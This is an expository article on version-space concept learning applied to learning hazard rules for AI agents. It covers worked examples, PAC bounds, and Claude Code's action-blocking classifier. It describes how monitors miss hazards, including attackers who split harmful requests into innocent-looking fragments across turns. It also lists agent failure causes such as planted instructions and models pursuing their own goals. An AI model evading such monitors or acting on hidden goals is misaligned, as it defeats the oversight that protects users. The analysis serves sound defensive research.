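# Learning a hazard concept from few labelled examples of unsafe behaviour

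## What it means to learn a hazard concept from examples

Concept learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns a yes-or-no category from labelled examples. Mitchell's (1997) textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* defines it as inferring a function with two possible outputs, true and false, from examples of its inputs and outputs. In his example, the program is given four days, each labelled by whether a friend enjoyed his water sport, and must predict which other days he would enjoy. Learning a hazard concept has the same set-up. The developer of an AI agent, a program that carries out work by issuing commands on its own, gives a learner a few actions labelled "hazardous" or "safe", and the learner must then judge unlabelled actions.

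A few labelled examples usually fit more than one rule, but many learning methods return only one. Version-space methods keep every rule that fits, so they can show which new actions those rules agree on and which they disagree on. This is useful when wrongly labelling an action "safe" could lead to someone losing a database.

### The parts of the problem, and a small example

An *instance* is an action, state, message or whole agent run that the learner has to classify. A *label* is a person's classification of an instance as hazardous or safe. The *hazard concept* is the true set of hazardous instances, which the learner is never given in full. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that classifies every possible instance as hazardous or safe, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers. The designer usually fixes this class by choosing a notation for rules, sometimes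 without realising it. A hypothesis is *consistent* with the examples if it gives each one the same label the person did. The *version space* is the set of all consistent hypotheses in the class.

Suppose an agent's actions differ in only four features: whether they touch a production system, meaning one that real users depend on (P), whether they are irreversible (I), whether they are unapproved by the person the agent works for (U), and whether they send data outside the organisation (E). Each feature is present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible actions. For example, PIU is an unapproved, irreversible change to a production system that sends no data outside the organisation. Developers look for similar features in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier for the coding agent that aims to block actions that are irreversible,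 destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

The hypothesis class holds 16 rules, each of the form "hazardous if all the features in this set are present". The rule {P, I} flags every irreversible action on a production system, whether or not it is approved and whether or not data leaves. Naming more features makes a rule narrower. A rule that names k features flags 2⁴⁻ᵏ actions, so {P, I, U, E} flags one action, {U} flags eight, and the empty rule { } flags all sixteen. The class has no rule under which nothing is hazardous. Mitchell's class for the water sport includes such a "never" rule, so the four-feature learner assumes slightly more from the start, namely that at least PIUE is hazardous.

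The example also assumes that the features are known, but in a real system U is the hard one to determine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined for *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the classifier recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

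The rules in a class are partially ordered by generality. One rule is at least as general as another if it flags every instance the other flags, and the other is then at least as specific. In the four-feature class, this happens exactly when the first rule's features are a subset of the second's, so {U} is more general than {I, U}. Some pairs have no ranking. For example, {P, I} and {I, U} both flag PIU and PIUE, but only {P, I} flags PI and only {I, U} flags IU. The designer can work out the whole order before seeing any labels, because it doesn't depend on which actions are really hazardous.

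Because of this order, the learner can store only the most specific surviving hypotheses, S, and the most general ones, G, instead of listing them all. These two boundaries determine every hypothesis between them. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains this under *Version-Space Learning*. Suppose the developer has supplied one label, which marks PIU, an unapproved and irreversible migration of a production database, as hazardous. A rule flags PIU only if every feature it names is among P, I and U, so eight rules survive. S contains {P, I, U} and G contains { }. All eight rules flag PIU and PIUE, but they disagree on the other 14 actions, which form the *disagreement region*. A learner that judges an action only when the surviving rules are unanimous will *abstain* on those 14. Its *coverage*, the share of instances it judges,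 is 2 in 16.

### The most specific hazard rule is the permissive one

"Specific" and "general" describe how many instances a rule marks as positive. Whether a specific rule is also cautious depends on what "positive" means. When it means "hazardous", a specific rule marks few actions as hazardous and allows the rest. In the example of the learner with one label, if the developer deploys {P, I, U}, the agent may delete a colleague's remote branches without asking, since that action (IU) does not touch production. If the developer deploys { }, the agent is not allowed to do anything, even list the files in its own folder. Acting on S risks *missed hazards* (hazardous instances judged safe), while acting on G risks *false alarms* (safe instances judged hazardous).

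Mitchell's chapter includes an algorithm, Find-S, that keeps only the most specific rule. He notes that it also assumes every instance is negative unless the learner's other knowledge entails the opposite. This assumption is harmless for water sports, but for hazards it means that the learner treats every action as safe until the labels force it to flag one. If the same algorithm is given examples of *allowed* behaviour, it treats every action as forbidden until an example shows otherwise. Claude Code contains a version of each concept. Anthropic ships a fixed list of tools that may always run because they cannot modify anything, which is a narrow concept of the allowed, and more than twenty rules describing what to block, which together approximate a concept of the hazardous.

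Published work uses both conventions. *AutoSpec* (2026), which presents a method for learning safety rules for language-model agents from labelled traces (records of the events in a run), treats "unsafe" as the positive label. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule fires, so a missed unsafe trace means that a rule is too narrow, and a false alarm means that a rule is too broad. Anthropic's error rates follow the same convention, so a "false negative" is a dangerous action that the classifier let through. Other researchers learn the set of permitted behaviour and make "permitted" the positive label. Writers on AI alignment who recommend a "conservative" concept are using this second convention, and they want a narrow concept of what is allowed. That is equivalent to a broad concept of hazardous behaviour, so their advice points towards G in the terms used here, although a reader who goes by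 the word "narrow" would look for it in S.

| | "Hazardous" is the positive label | "Allowed" is the positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving rule that blocks least | most specific (in S) | most general (in G) |
| Surviving rule that blocks most | most general (in G) | most specific (in S) |
| Missed hazard | false negative | false positive |
| False alarm | false positive | false negative |

Turning a hazard rule into a rule about allowed actions changes "and" to "or". The rule {P, I} makes an action hazardous if it affects production and is irreversible, so an action is allowed if it leaves production alone or is reversible. If a developer instead wants actions to be "allowed if reversible and approved", the equivalent hazard rule is "hazardous if irreversible or unapproved", which none of the 16 rules can express. The correspondence between the table's two columns holds only if the designer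 converts the hypothesis class as well as the labels.

### Where the idea came from, and why the class must leave rules out

The general-to-specific order is older than version spaces. Mitchell's chapter traces the study of concept learning to Bruner and colleagues' 1957 work on human subjects, and credits Plotkin with an early formal definition of "more general than" in 1970. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) built a learning method on this order. The method represents all the rules consistent with the data so far and eliminates those that conflict with each new instance. He discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. A journal paper, *Generalization as Search*, followed in 1982.

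Mitchell's water-sport example has 96 possible days, and hence 2⁹⁶ possible sets of days, but its class can express only 973 of them. The four-feature class also leaves out most sets, with 16 rules for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of actions. Admitting every possible set would guarantee that the class contains the true hazard concept.

Suppose a learner has three labelled examples. The production migration PIU is hazardous, UE (posting an internal script to a public site without asking) is hazardous, and PI, an approved migration, is safe. With the class of 16 rules, a rule that fits both hazardous labels can name only features that the two actions share, which leaves {U} and { }. The empty rule { } wrongly flags the approved migration, so only {U} remains, and it classifies all 16 actions. With the unrestricted class, 2¹³ = 8,192 sets fit the three labels. For any of the 13 unlabelled actions,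 these sets can be paired so that the two sets in each pair differ only on that action. Exactly 4,096 sets therefore classify the action as hazardous and 4,096 as safe, so the learner has memorised three labels without learning how to classify any other action.

Mitchell concludes that, in general, a learner with no prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". He had already written a paper on the subject, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). The textbook chapter defines a learner's *inductive bias* as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the labelled examples and the description of a new instance, the learner's judgement can be deduced. For the learner that abstains unless the survivors are unanimous, the bias is the single assumption that the true concept is in the class. If it is, and the labels are correct, then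 the true concept is one of the survivors, so any unanimous judgement must be correct. The case where the concept is in the class and every label is correct is called the *realisable case*.

Learning requires some bias, and a hard restriction is one way to supply it. Poole and Mackworth contrast this with a preference bias. Their example is decision trees, which can represent any set of instances, although the learning algorithm prefers small trees.

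The restriction can exclude the real hazard. Suppose that hazard is an unapproved action that is either irreversible or sends data outside. This concept fits all three labels above, but the class cannot express it because it contains an "or". The learner settles on {U} without signalling any uncertainty and raises false alarms on two actions, U and PU. If the developer then labels U safe, no rule in the class fits the labels. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) called this a fundamental difficulty of the methods of their day, because a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, in an unsuitable fixed language. They proposed ways for a program to extend its language. A set of rules of which any may fire, as in *AutoSpec*, is one richer language that can express an "or". However, richer classes generally leave more candidates that fit the same labels, so the developer needs more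 examples.

### Few examples, wrong labels and unknown hazards

Developers have few examples of dangerous behaviour. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary operation, staging it can cause the very harm in question, and an incident becomes an example only if somebody notices it and writes it down. Anthropic evaluated its Claude Code classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, but had only 52 real dangerous actions, drawn from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic says the number is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. With 52 cases, each one changes the measured miss rate by nearly two percentage points. Anthropic added 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, which are far easier to obtain but can contain only the kinds of leak that their makers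 thought to generate. The classifier is a language model following written criteria, not a version-space learner, and Anthropic used the 52 cases to test it, but a developer who wanted to train a learner on real incidents would face the same shortage of examples.

Scarcity is one defect that a set of labels can have. Two others look similar from outside and need different remedies.

When the only problem is too few examples, every label is correct but several rules fit the labels. The learner can detect this by itself because those rules classify some cases differently. Further correct labels reduce these differences.

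A wrong label causes a different problem, because it can make the learner discard the true rule. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the same textbook by Poole and Mackworth, lists the absence of noise among the approach's assumptions and warns that one misclassified example can throw off the system. Suppose the true rule is {U} and a tired reviewer marks UE as safe. That eliminates {U} for good. Another reviewer then correctly marks U as hazardous, after watching the agent search configuration files for credentials nobody gave it. Only {U} and { } flag that action, and the wrong label has removed both, so the version space is empty. The learner is now useless, but the developer at least knows that something is wrong. Reviewers do lose focus in practice. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that people stop paying close attention to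 what they approve. Most of those approvals may well be right, but a log of them would be a risky source of "safe" labels.

Labellers who do not know every hazard can still produce consistent labels. If the true rule is still {U}, but every labeller thinks of hazards as unapproved, irreversible damage to production, they will sincerely and consistently mark both UE and U as safe. The rule {P, I, U} fits all their labels, so the version space never becomes empty, and each further label from them brings the learner closer to a rule that catches only two of the eight hazardous actions. Collecting more data from these labellers does not help, and neither does having them check one another's work, because they all overlook the same hazard. Somebody has to bring in knowledge of that hazard.

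Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: too much initiative, honest mistakes, instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads, and a model pursuing goals of its own. The company tuned its classifier to the first two because internal testing had supplied specific examples of them. It argues that blocking an action works whatever the cause. That is right for a deletion or an upload that would look the same in all four cases. The argument is less reassuring for actions that only an attacker or a hostile model would think of, since the tuning examples came from neither.

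## What is proved when every label is correct

The candidate elimination algorithm updates S and G each time a new label arrives. Mitchell introduced it in 1977 as a method guaranteed to find every rule that fits the labels, without ever backtracking to an earlier choice to try another.

### Candidate elimination, one label at a time

At the start, every rule in the class is a survivor, so in the four-feature example S holds {P, I, U, E} and G holds { }.

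When the developer labels an action hazardous, the learner:

1. removes from G every rule that does not flag the action;
2. replaces each rule in S that does not flag the action with its minimal generalisations that do, keeping only those that are at least as specific as some rule in G;
3. removes from S any rule that is more general than another rule in S.

When the developer labels an action safe, the learner does the reverse:

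1. removes from S every rule that flags the action;
2. replaces each rule in G that flags the action with its minimal specialisations that do not, keeping only those that are at least as general as some rule in S;
3. removes from G any rule that is more specific than another rule in G.

"Minimal" means the learner changes the rule no more than necessary. In the four-feature class, it generalises a rule by deleting the features that the hazardous action lacks, and specialises a rule by adding one feature that the safe action lacks. Often several features would work, and then G branches.

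Suppose the first label marks the production migration PIU as hazardous. The migration sends no data outside, so the rule {P, I, U, E} does not flag it. The learner therefore deletes E, and S becomes {P, I, U}. The rule { } already flags PIU and stays in G. S and G now bound the eight rules already described, which disagree on 14 actions.

Next, the developer labels PU safe. Perhaps the agent switched off a feature of the live site without asking, and anyone could have switched it back on. The rule { } flags PU, so the learner has to add I or E. It keeps {I} and discards {E}, because {E} would not flag the hazardous migration. Four rules now fit the labels: {I}, {P, I}, {I, U} and {P, I, U}. All four classify the eight reversible actions as safe and PIU and PIUE as hazardous, but they differ on the remaining six actions.

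In the third example, IU, the agent permanently deleted some of its own temporary files without asking, and the label is safe. Since {I} flags IU, the learner narrows it by adding P or E, and again discards the version with E because it does not flag the migration. G now holds {P, I} and S still holds {P, I, U}. These are the only two rules left, and they differ only on PI and PIE, the approved but irreversible changes to production. A label on either action would leave the same single rule in S and G, and the learner would have identified the concept exactly.

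The learner reaches the same S and G whatever the order of the labels. If the two safe labels come first, G holds {E} and {P, I}, since no label yet contradicts the hypothesis that every transfer of data outside is hazardous. When the label on the migration arrives, the learner removes {E} from G and widens S to {P, I, U}, which leaves the same two hypotheses as before.

In this class, a safe label can make the learner remove the rule in S but never replace it. S has only one member, and any narrower rule would miss a known hazard, so removing that member leaves no rule that fits all the labels.

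Mitchell's water-sport example in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* ends in a similar state. Four labelled days reduce the 973 rules to six, with one in S and two in G.

### Why the two boundaries are enough

Once the learner has updated S and G, it can discard the labelled examples. This is justified by a theorem in Mitchell's chapter that a rule in the class is consistent with all the examples exactly when it is at least as general as some rule in S and at least as specific as some rule in G.

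If a rule h lies between a rule s in S and a rule g in G, then h fits every label. The rule s flags every action labelled hazardous, and h flags everything that s flags, so h flags all of those actions too. The rule g flags no action labelled safe, and h flags nothing that g doesn't, so h flags none of those.

Mitchell leaves the other direction as an exercise, and the proof is short when the class is finite. We can start at any surviving rule and keep moving to a more general surviving rule while one exists. Each move reaches a new rule, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a rule in G. Moving to more specific surviving rules leads to a rule in S in the same way.

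In an infinite class these moves may never stop. Suppose every action has a risk score and each rule has the form "hazardous if the score is above t", where t can be any real number. If an action that scores 0.8 is hazardous and one that scores 0.3 is safe, then t can be 0.3 or any larger number below 0.8. A slightly larger t always fits too, so no rule is the most specific, and S is empty even though infinitely many rules survive. Rewriting the rules as "at or above t" gives S a member but leaves G empty. The theorem therefore applies only where S and G are well defined.

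The theorem concerns only which rules fit the labels, so it holds whether or not the labels are true. It would hold even if a reviewer had labelled the actions by tossing a coin.

### The unanimity guarantee and its two assumptions

The central guarantee does depend on the truth of the labels. In the realisable case, every action that all the rules in S flag is hazardous, and every action that no rule in G flags is safe. The proof has five steps:

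1. The true concept is one of the rules in the class.
2. Every label agrees with the true concept, so the true concept fits all the labels.
3. The version space contains every rule in the class that fits all the labels, so it contains the true concept.
4. Suppose that all the rules in S flag an action. Every survivor is at least as general as some rule in S, so every survivor flags the action. The true concept is a survivor, so the action is hazardous.
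5. Suppose that no rule in G flags an action. Every survivor is at least as specific as some rule in G, so no survivor flags the action. The true concept is a survivor, so the action is safe.

This argument does not use probability, so the examples do not have to be typical, random or numerous. A unanimous judgement is as certain after one label as after a thousand. More labels give the developer more coverage, which rises from 2 actions to 10 and then to 14 in the example above.

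Step 1 fails if the class does not contain the true concept. Suppose an action is hazardous if it is an irreversible change to production *or* an unapproved transfer of data outside. All three labels in the example are correct for this concept, and they still leave the learner with two rules, {P, I} and {P, I, U}. Both rules classify UE, PUE and IUE as safe, so the learner does too, without abstaining, although all three actions are hazardous. The error would show up only if somebody labelled one of the three, which would leave the version space empty.

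The features can cause the same failure. An agent performs an IU action if it deletes its own temporary files or a colleague's remote branches without asking. If the developer labels deleting the temporary files safe, the learner classifies deleting the branches as safe too. No rule using these four features can separate the two cases, so a richer notation for combining them would not help. The developer would have to add a feature, such as who owns the deleted data.

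A learner that abstains may be right about everything it judges while it still judges few instances, even if its class lacks the true concept. After the first label in the example, the learner judges only PIU and PIUE, and both are hazardous under the concept with the "or". Mitchell's chapter describes a learner with such a class as certain to misclassify some instances, which is true once a single rule remains but too strong for a learner that abstains.

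Step 2 fails if a label is wrong. Suppose the true rule is {P, U}, so every unapproved change to production is hazardous, and the reviewer marked PU safe by mistake. That label removes {P, U} from the version space. After the third label, which is correct, the remaining rules are again {P, I} and {P, I, U}, and both wrongly classify PU and PUE as safe. Step 3 then fails too, so the remaining rules can all agree and still be wrong.

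### One most specific rule, but sometimes a thousand most general ones

The sizes of S and G depend on the class. S has only one member when the class is *closed under intersection*, which means that for any two rules in the class, another rule in the class flags exactly the actions that both of them flag. The four-feature class has this property. For example, {P, I, U} flags exactly the actions that both {P, I} and {I, U} flag.

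This gives a single most specific rule, which is the intersection of all the rules in a finite class that flag every known hazard. The intersection is itself in the class, flags every known hazard, and is at least as specific as every other rule that does so. If any of those rules also fits the safe labels, the intersection does too, because it flags only what that rule flags. In the four-feature class, the learner finds the intersection by listing the features that all the hazardous examples share. Floyd and Warmuth describe a geometric case, in which the concept is an upright rectangle in the plane. The most specific rule is the smallest such rectangle around the positive points, and the learner has to store only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost of them.

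Closure under intersection does not limit the size of G. *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Haussler, 1988) showed that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples even when each rule is just a list of required features. The growth comes from the safe examples. To avoid flagging a safe action, a rule must require at least one feature that the action lacks, and if the action lacks several, the learner cannot tell which one matters.

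The four features are enough to show the effect. Suppose PIUE is hazardous while the pairs PI and UE are safe. A surviving rule must name P or I to avoid flagging UE, and U or E to avoid flagging PI. The smallest such rules name one feature from each pair, so G contains {P, U}, {P, E}, {I, U} and {I, E}.

Now suppose there are 2k features in k pairs. One hazardous example has all the features, and each of k safe examples lacks both features of one pair and has all the rest. A most general rule names exactly one feature from each pair, so G has 2ᵏ members. That is 1,024 members from 11 labels when k = 10, and more than a million from 21 labels when k = 20. S has one member in every case. The boundaries were meant to summarise the labels compactly, but here storing the labels themselves would take far less space.

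S can also grow if hazards consist of combinations of steps. Suppose each instance is a run of two steps, and a rule describes what the two steps must be like, in either order. In one hazardous run, the agent reads a password without approval and then sends a file outside with approval. In another, it reads a password with approval and then sends a file outside without approval. If the learner matches the two reading steps and the two sending steps, the narrowest common rule is "one step reads a password and the other sends data outside". If it matches the two unapproved steps instead, the rule is "one step is unapproved, whatever the other is". Both rules fit both runs, and neither is more general than the other, so S has two members. Every further run adds another choice of which steps to match.

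Haussler studied classes like this one in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989), where each instance is a scene with exactly two objects and each object has only yes-or-no attributes. He proved that both S and G can grow exponentially with the number of examples as the number of attributes increases. He also proved that deciding whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labels is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

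### Classifying an action without listing G

A large G need not stop the learner from classifying actions. The learner can add an action to its examples with the trial label "hazardous", check whether any rule in the class fits the enlarged set, and then do the same with the label "safe". If some rule fits under each label, the surviving rules disagree about the action. If a rule fits under only one label, all surviving rules give the action that label. If no rule fits under either, the version space was already empty.

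The *consistency problem* is to decide whether a class contains a rule that fits a set of labels. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) showed that a learner that can solve this problem efficiently can carry out most version-space operations directly on the labelled examples, even when S or G is infinite or undefined. The problem is easy for rules based on a risk score, because some rule "above t" fits exactly when every hazardous action scores higher than every safe one. If an action that scores 0.3 is labelled safe and one that scores 0.8 is labelled hazardous, a new action that scores 0.5 could receive either label, so it is in dispute, while one that scores 0.9 must be hazardous.

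*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) gives a two-step procedure that solves the consistency problem for lists of features. The learner first builds the most specific rule that covers the hazardous examples, then checks whether that rule flags any safe example. If it does, no rule in the class fits all the examples.

In the main example, PIU is labelled hazardous, and PU and IU are labelled safe. To test UE, the learner adds it as a hazardous example. UE and PIU share only U, and the rule {U} flags the safe action PU, so no surviving rule flags UE and the learner can classify it as safe. To test PI, the learner adds it as a hazardous example. PI and PIU share P and I, and the rule {P, I} flags neither safe action, so at least one surviving rule flags PI. The learner then adds PI as a safe example instead, and the rule {P, I, U} still fits, so PI is in dispute.

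The same procedure works for the pairs of features that make G so large. With k = 50, there are 100 features and 51 labels, and G has about 10¹⁵ members. To determine whether any member of G flags a new action, the learner compares the action with the one hazardous example, then checks the features they share against the 50 safe examples. This takes at most 5,100 single-feature comparisons.

Five years before the general result, Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, proposed a version-space representation that keeps S but replaces G with a list of the negative examples. For instances described by features, including features whose values form a hierarchy, learning with this representation takes time polynomial in the amount of data, even in the worst case.

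Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, proved that a learner can reason efficiently with a version space if and only if an efficient algorithm exists for the consistency problem. Their result extended efficient reasoning with version spaces to several new classes of rules, including halfspaces and 1-decision lists. A halfspace rule adds up weighted features and flags an action if the total passes a threshold. A 1-decision list checks single features in a fixed order, as in "if approved, safe; otherwise, if irreversible, hazardous; otherwise, safe".

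Because of the "only if", Haussler's NP-completeness result rules out any such shortcut for the two-step runs unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. Haussler also shows that a learner can efficiently find a good approximation to the concept if the number of objects per scene has a fixed limit and the learner can also ask whether a proposed rule flags only positive instances. For hazards, the developer would have to answer questions such as "Is every run that this rule flags hazardous?" That is much harder than labelling one run, and a developer who could answer reliably would already know a great deal about the concept.

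### Three ways to act on the surviving rules

The developer must choose how the agent handles disputed actions. Using S blocks only the actions that every surviving rule flags, while using G blocks every action that at least one surviving rule flags. A third option is to judge an action only when all the surviving rules agree, and to abstain otherwise.

In the main example, the three options work out as follows.

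| Labels so far | Surviving rules | Blocked when acting on S | Blocked when acting on G | Judged only if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIU hazardous | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 hazardous, 0 safe, 14 abstentions |
| then PU safe | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 hazardous, 8 safe, 6 abstentions |
| then IU safe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 hazardous, 12 safe, 2 abstentions |

In the realisable case, acting on S or on G guarantees *one-sided error*, which means that one kind of mistake is impossible and the other is limited. Acting on S never causes a false alarm and can miss hazards only among the disputed actions. Acting on G never misses a hazard and can raise false alarms only among the disputed actions. After two labels, six actions are in dispute. If the true rule is {I}, acting on S misses all six and acting on G makes no mistakes. If the true rule is {P, I, U}, acting on S makes no mistakes and acting on G raises six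 false alarms.

The number of actions blocked under S never changes in the table, because safe labels do not alter S in this class. A developer who acts on S can improve the learner only by finding more hazards, and examples of hazards are scarce. A developer who acts on G starts with an agent whose every action is blocked, but each informative safe label unblocks some actions, and ordinary operation supplies plenty of safe examples. As long as the safe labels are correct, this is a practical argument for G in addition to the argument from caution.

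Acting on G means using all of its members together. A developer might prefer to deploy just one, since a rule that names few features is easy to read. In the example with two pairs of features, {P, U} on its own would allow IE, an irreversible transfer of data outside, although {I, E} also survives and flags it. Picking the shortest rule doesn't solve this, and Haussler proved that finding a consistent list with the fewest features is NP-hard.

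The options also differ in how much they assume. Mitchell compares the unanimous learner, which assumes that the true concept is in the class, with a rote learner that assumes nothing about new instances. The rote learner stores the labelled examples and refuses to classify anything else, like a list of exact commands to allow or block. Acting on S, as Find-S does, keeps the unanimous learner's assumption and treats disputed actions as safe by default, while acting on G treats them as unsafe. Neither default follows from the labels, so the developer has to choose by weighing the harm of a missed hazard against that of a false alarm.

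Abstention avoids that choice in practice when the agent asks a person, whose answer settles whether the action is unsafe and also eliminates at least one surviving rule. If the agent instead refuses every action on which the learner abstains, it behaves exactly as it would under G, and if it goes ahead with every such action, it behaves exactly as it would under S.

If nobody is available to answer, the learner can take a majority vote of the surviving rules. Mitchell's chapter notes that the share of these rules that classify a case as positive can be read as the probability that it is positive, if every rule in the class was equally likely at the start. That is a strong assumption about hazards, and a majority vote has neither of the one-sided guarantees. After the second label in the example, only {I} classifies an approved, irreversible action away from production as hazardous, and the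 other three surviving rules classify it as safe. A majority vote would let the agent go ahead, although the action has a one-in-four chance of being hazardous under the equal-likelihood assumption.

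## What is proved when examples are few

In the realisable case, every unanimous judgement is correct, but this guarantee doesn't determine how many actions will stay in dispute or how often a single surviving rule will be wrong. Both depend on which examples the developer happens to collect, so the results below add an assumption about where the examples come from to the existing assumptions that the true concept is in the class and that every label is correct.

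### How many examples a consistent learner needs

Suppose the developer draws m actions at random, each independently of the others, from the same stream of actions that the learner will later judge. A consistent learner then picks any rule that fits all m labels. The developer sets two tolerances: ε is the largest acceptable share of misclassified actions, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of ending up with a rule that misclassifies more than that. Researchers call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, give the usual sample size for a finite class of |H| rules:

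m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The derivation takes four steps. Call a rule bad if it misclassifies more than a share ε of the actions.

1. A bad rule fits one random label with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It fits all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm).
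4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

If each rule lists which of 20 yes-or-no features an action must have to be hazardous, there are 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, which rounds up to 338 examples. With probability at least 95%, every rule that fits all 338 labels misclassifies at most 5% of actions.

Doubling the number of features to 40 gives about a trillion rules but raises the sample size only to 615, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Requiring greater accuracy raises it more, to 1,686 examples with 20 features and ε at 0.01. Restricting the class of rules is also essential. If the learner admitted every possible set of actions over 20 features, ln|H| would be about 727,000 and the bound would be about 14.5 million examples, almost fourteen times the number of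 possible actions.

### The narrowest rule makes only one kind of error

These 338 examples limit the total share of errors. How those errors divide between false alarms and missed hazards depends on which surviving rule the learner picks. The unanimity guarantee implies that a learner acting on the most specific rule never raises a false alarm, so all its errors are missed hazards.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, apply such a learner to an unknown safety rule for a chatbot. They study attackers who split a harmful request into fragments that look innocent on their own and send them over several turns. The monitor knows the n possible fragments, and answering becomes unsafe once every fragment in some unknown set S has appeared. Each training example is a conversation so far, labelled 1 if answering the latest message would be unsafe and 0 otherwise.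 The learner keeps the fragments common to all the unsafe conversations. They prove that (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, which for 20 fragments is again 338, and that the learner makes no false-positive errors. They present the proof as standard.

The label 1 means "unsafe to answer", so a false positive is a needless refusal. The theorem rules these out, but the learner can still miss hazards. Suppose fragments 3 and 7 together make an answer unsafe, but every unsafe conversation in the training data also happens to contain fragment 9. The learner will then require all three fragments before it refuses, so an attacker who uses 3 and 7 but leaves out 9 will get an answer.

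For safety, a guarantee against false alarms is less useful to a developer than a guarantee against missed unsafe behaviour. A monitor that never flags anything raises no false alarms, and it can also meet the accuracy target. If 2% of conversations are unsafe, it is wrong on 2% of all conversations, which is under the 5% that the bound allows.

The share of *hazards* that the learner misses is more informative. Only hazardous examples change the most specific rule, so the developer can apply the same derivation to hazardous actions alone. With 20 features, 338 hazardous examples are enough to ensure with 95% probability that the learner misses at most 5% of hazards. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real dangerous actions. If a developer trained this learner on 52 random hazards, the same formula would ensure only that it misses at most about 32% of hazards.

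Choosing the most specific rule is close to the best any learner can do if both kinds of error count equally, even though all of that rule's errors are the dangerous kind. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved that in any class closed under intersection, the most specific rule has an error rate of at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of instances that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and for lists of 20 features it is 20. No learner can guarantee a better rate, apart from the constant.

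The form of the rule determines which kind of error the learner is guaranteed to avoid. Suppose instead that an action is hazardous if it has *any* of the features on an unknown list. The learner can then use safe examples, flagging every action with a feature that no safe example has had. No safe example has a feature on the true list, so this learner never misses a hazard. By the same calculation, 338 safe examples limit its false alarms to 5% of safe actions, with probability 95%. Safe examples are plentiful, so a developer with good reason to believe that the hazards have this "any of" form should use this learner. The guarantee fails if the hazard is a combination of features such as {P, I}, which no "any of" rule can express.

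### Rare hazards

A random sample may contain no example of a rare hazard. If a hazard makes up 1 in 1,000 actions, the probability that none of 1,000 random examples contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A developer needs about 3,000 examples to bring that down to 5%. If ten separate hazards are each this rare, a developer with 1,000 examples should expect to have no case of three or four of them.

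One example of a hazard is also far too few to learn its boundary. If 1 in 1,000 random actions is hazardous, collecting 338 hazardous examples takes about 338,000 actions, and a person has to label all of them correctly.

If someone can produce a rare case on purpose, its rarity is not a good reason for a developer to accept a monitor that misses it. La Malfa and colleagues construct a small example with a monitor that classifies every conversation as safe. The only unsafe conversation contains two fragments, and its probability in the data can be arbitrarily low, so the monitor's average error can be too. An attacker who sends the two fragments still succeeds every time.

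Developers can reduce the problem by collecting hazardous and safe examples separately, for instance by keeping a file of incidents alongside ordinary logs. They then control how many hazardous examples the learner receives. However, a random sample of incidents is harder to obtain than a random sample of logs.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

The PAC guarantee allows a learner to misclassify a small share of actions without identifying which ones. Rivest and Sloan proposed a stricter standard. They call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "yes" only on positive instances and "no" only on negative ones. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a share ε of instances. A learner that satisfies both conditions is reliable and "probably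 almost always" useful.

Rivest and Sloan showed that a learner can reach this standard even for complicated concepts if a teacher splits them into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. Their example is the definition of a dependent in American tax law, which the teacher breaks into pieces such as "my child or my parent". Each piece combines two quantities the learner already has, using "and" or "or", so there are few enough candidate rules to list. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples. For each later piece, it uses only examples on which all the candidates for the earlier pieces agree, so that it can be sure of the earlier answers. The finished program abstains if the candidates for any piece disagree, and it can report which piece caused the doubt. For a hazard rule, that would let a developer ask for more examples of, say, "unapproved" without revisiting the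 rest. The method requires a teacher who already knows how the concept breaks down.

Without such lessons, reliable learning is very hard. Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, analysed it by reducing it to one-sided learning. A reliable hazard learner can combine one learner that never raises false alarms with another that never misses hazards, and abstain whenever they differ. It is useful only if the first misses few hazards and the second raises few false alarms. Kivinen proved that no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn lists of required features in this way, even though 338 examples were enough for the PAC guarantee with 20 features.

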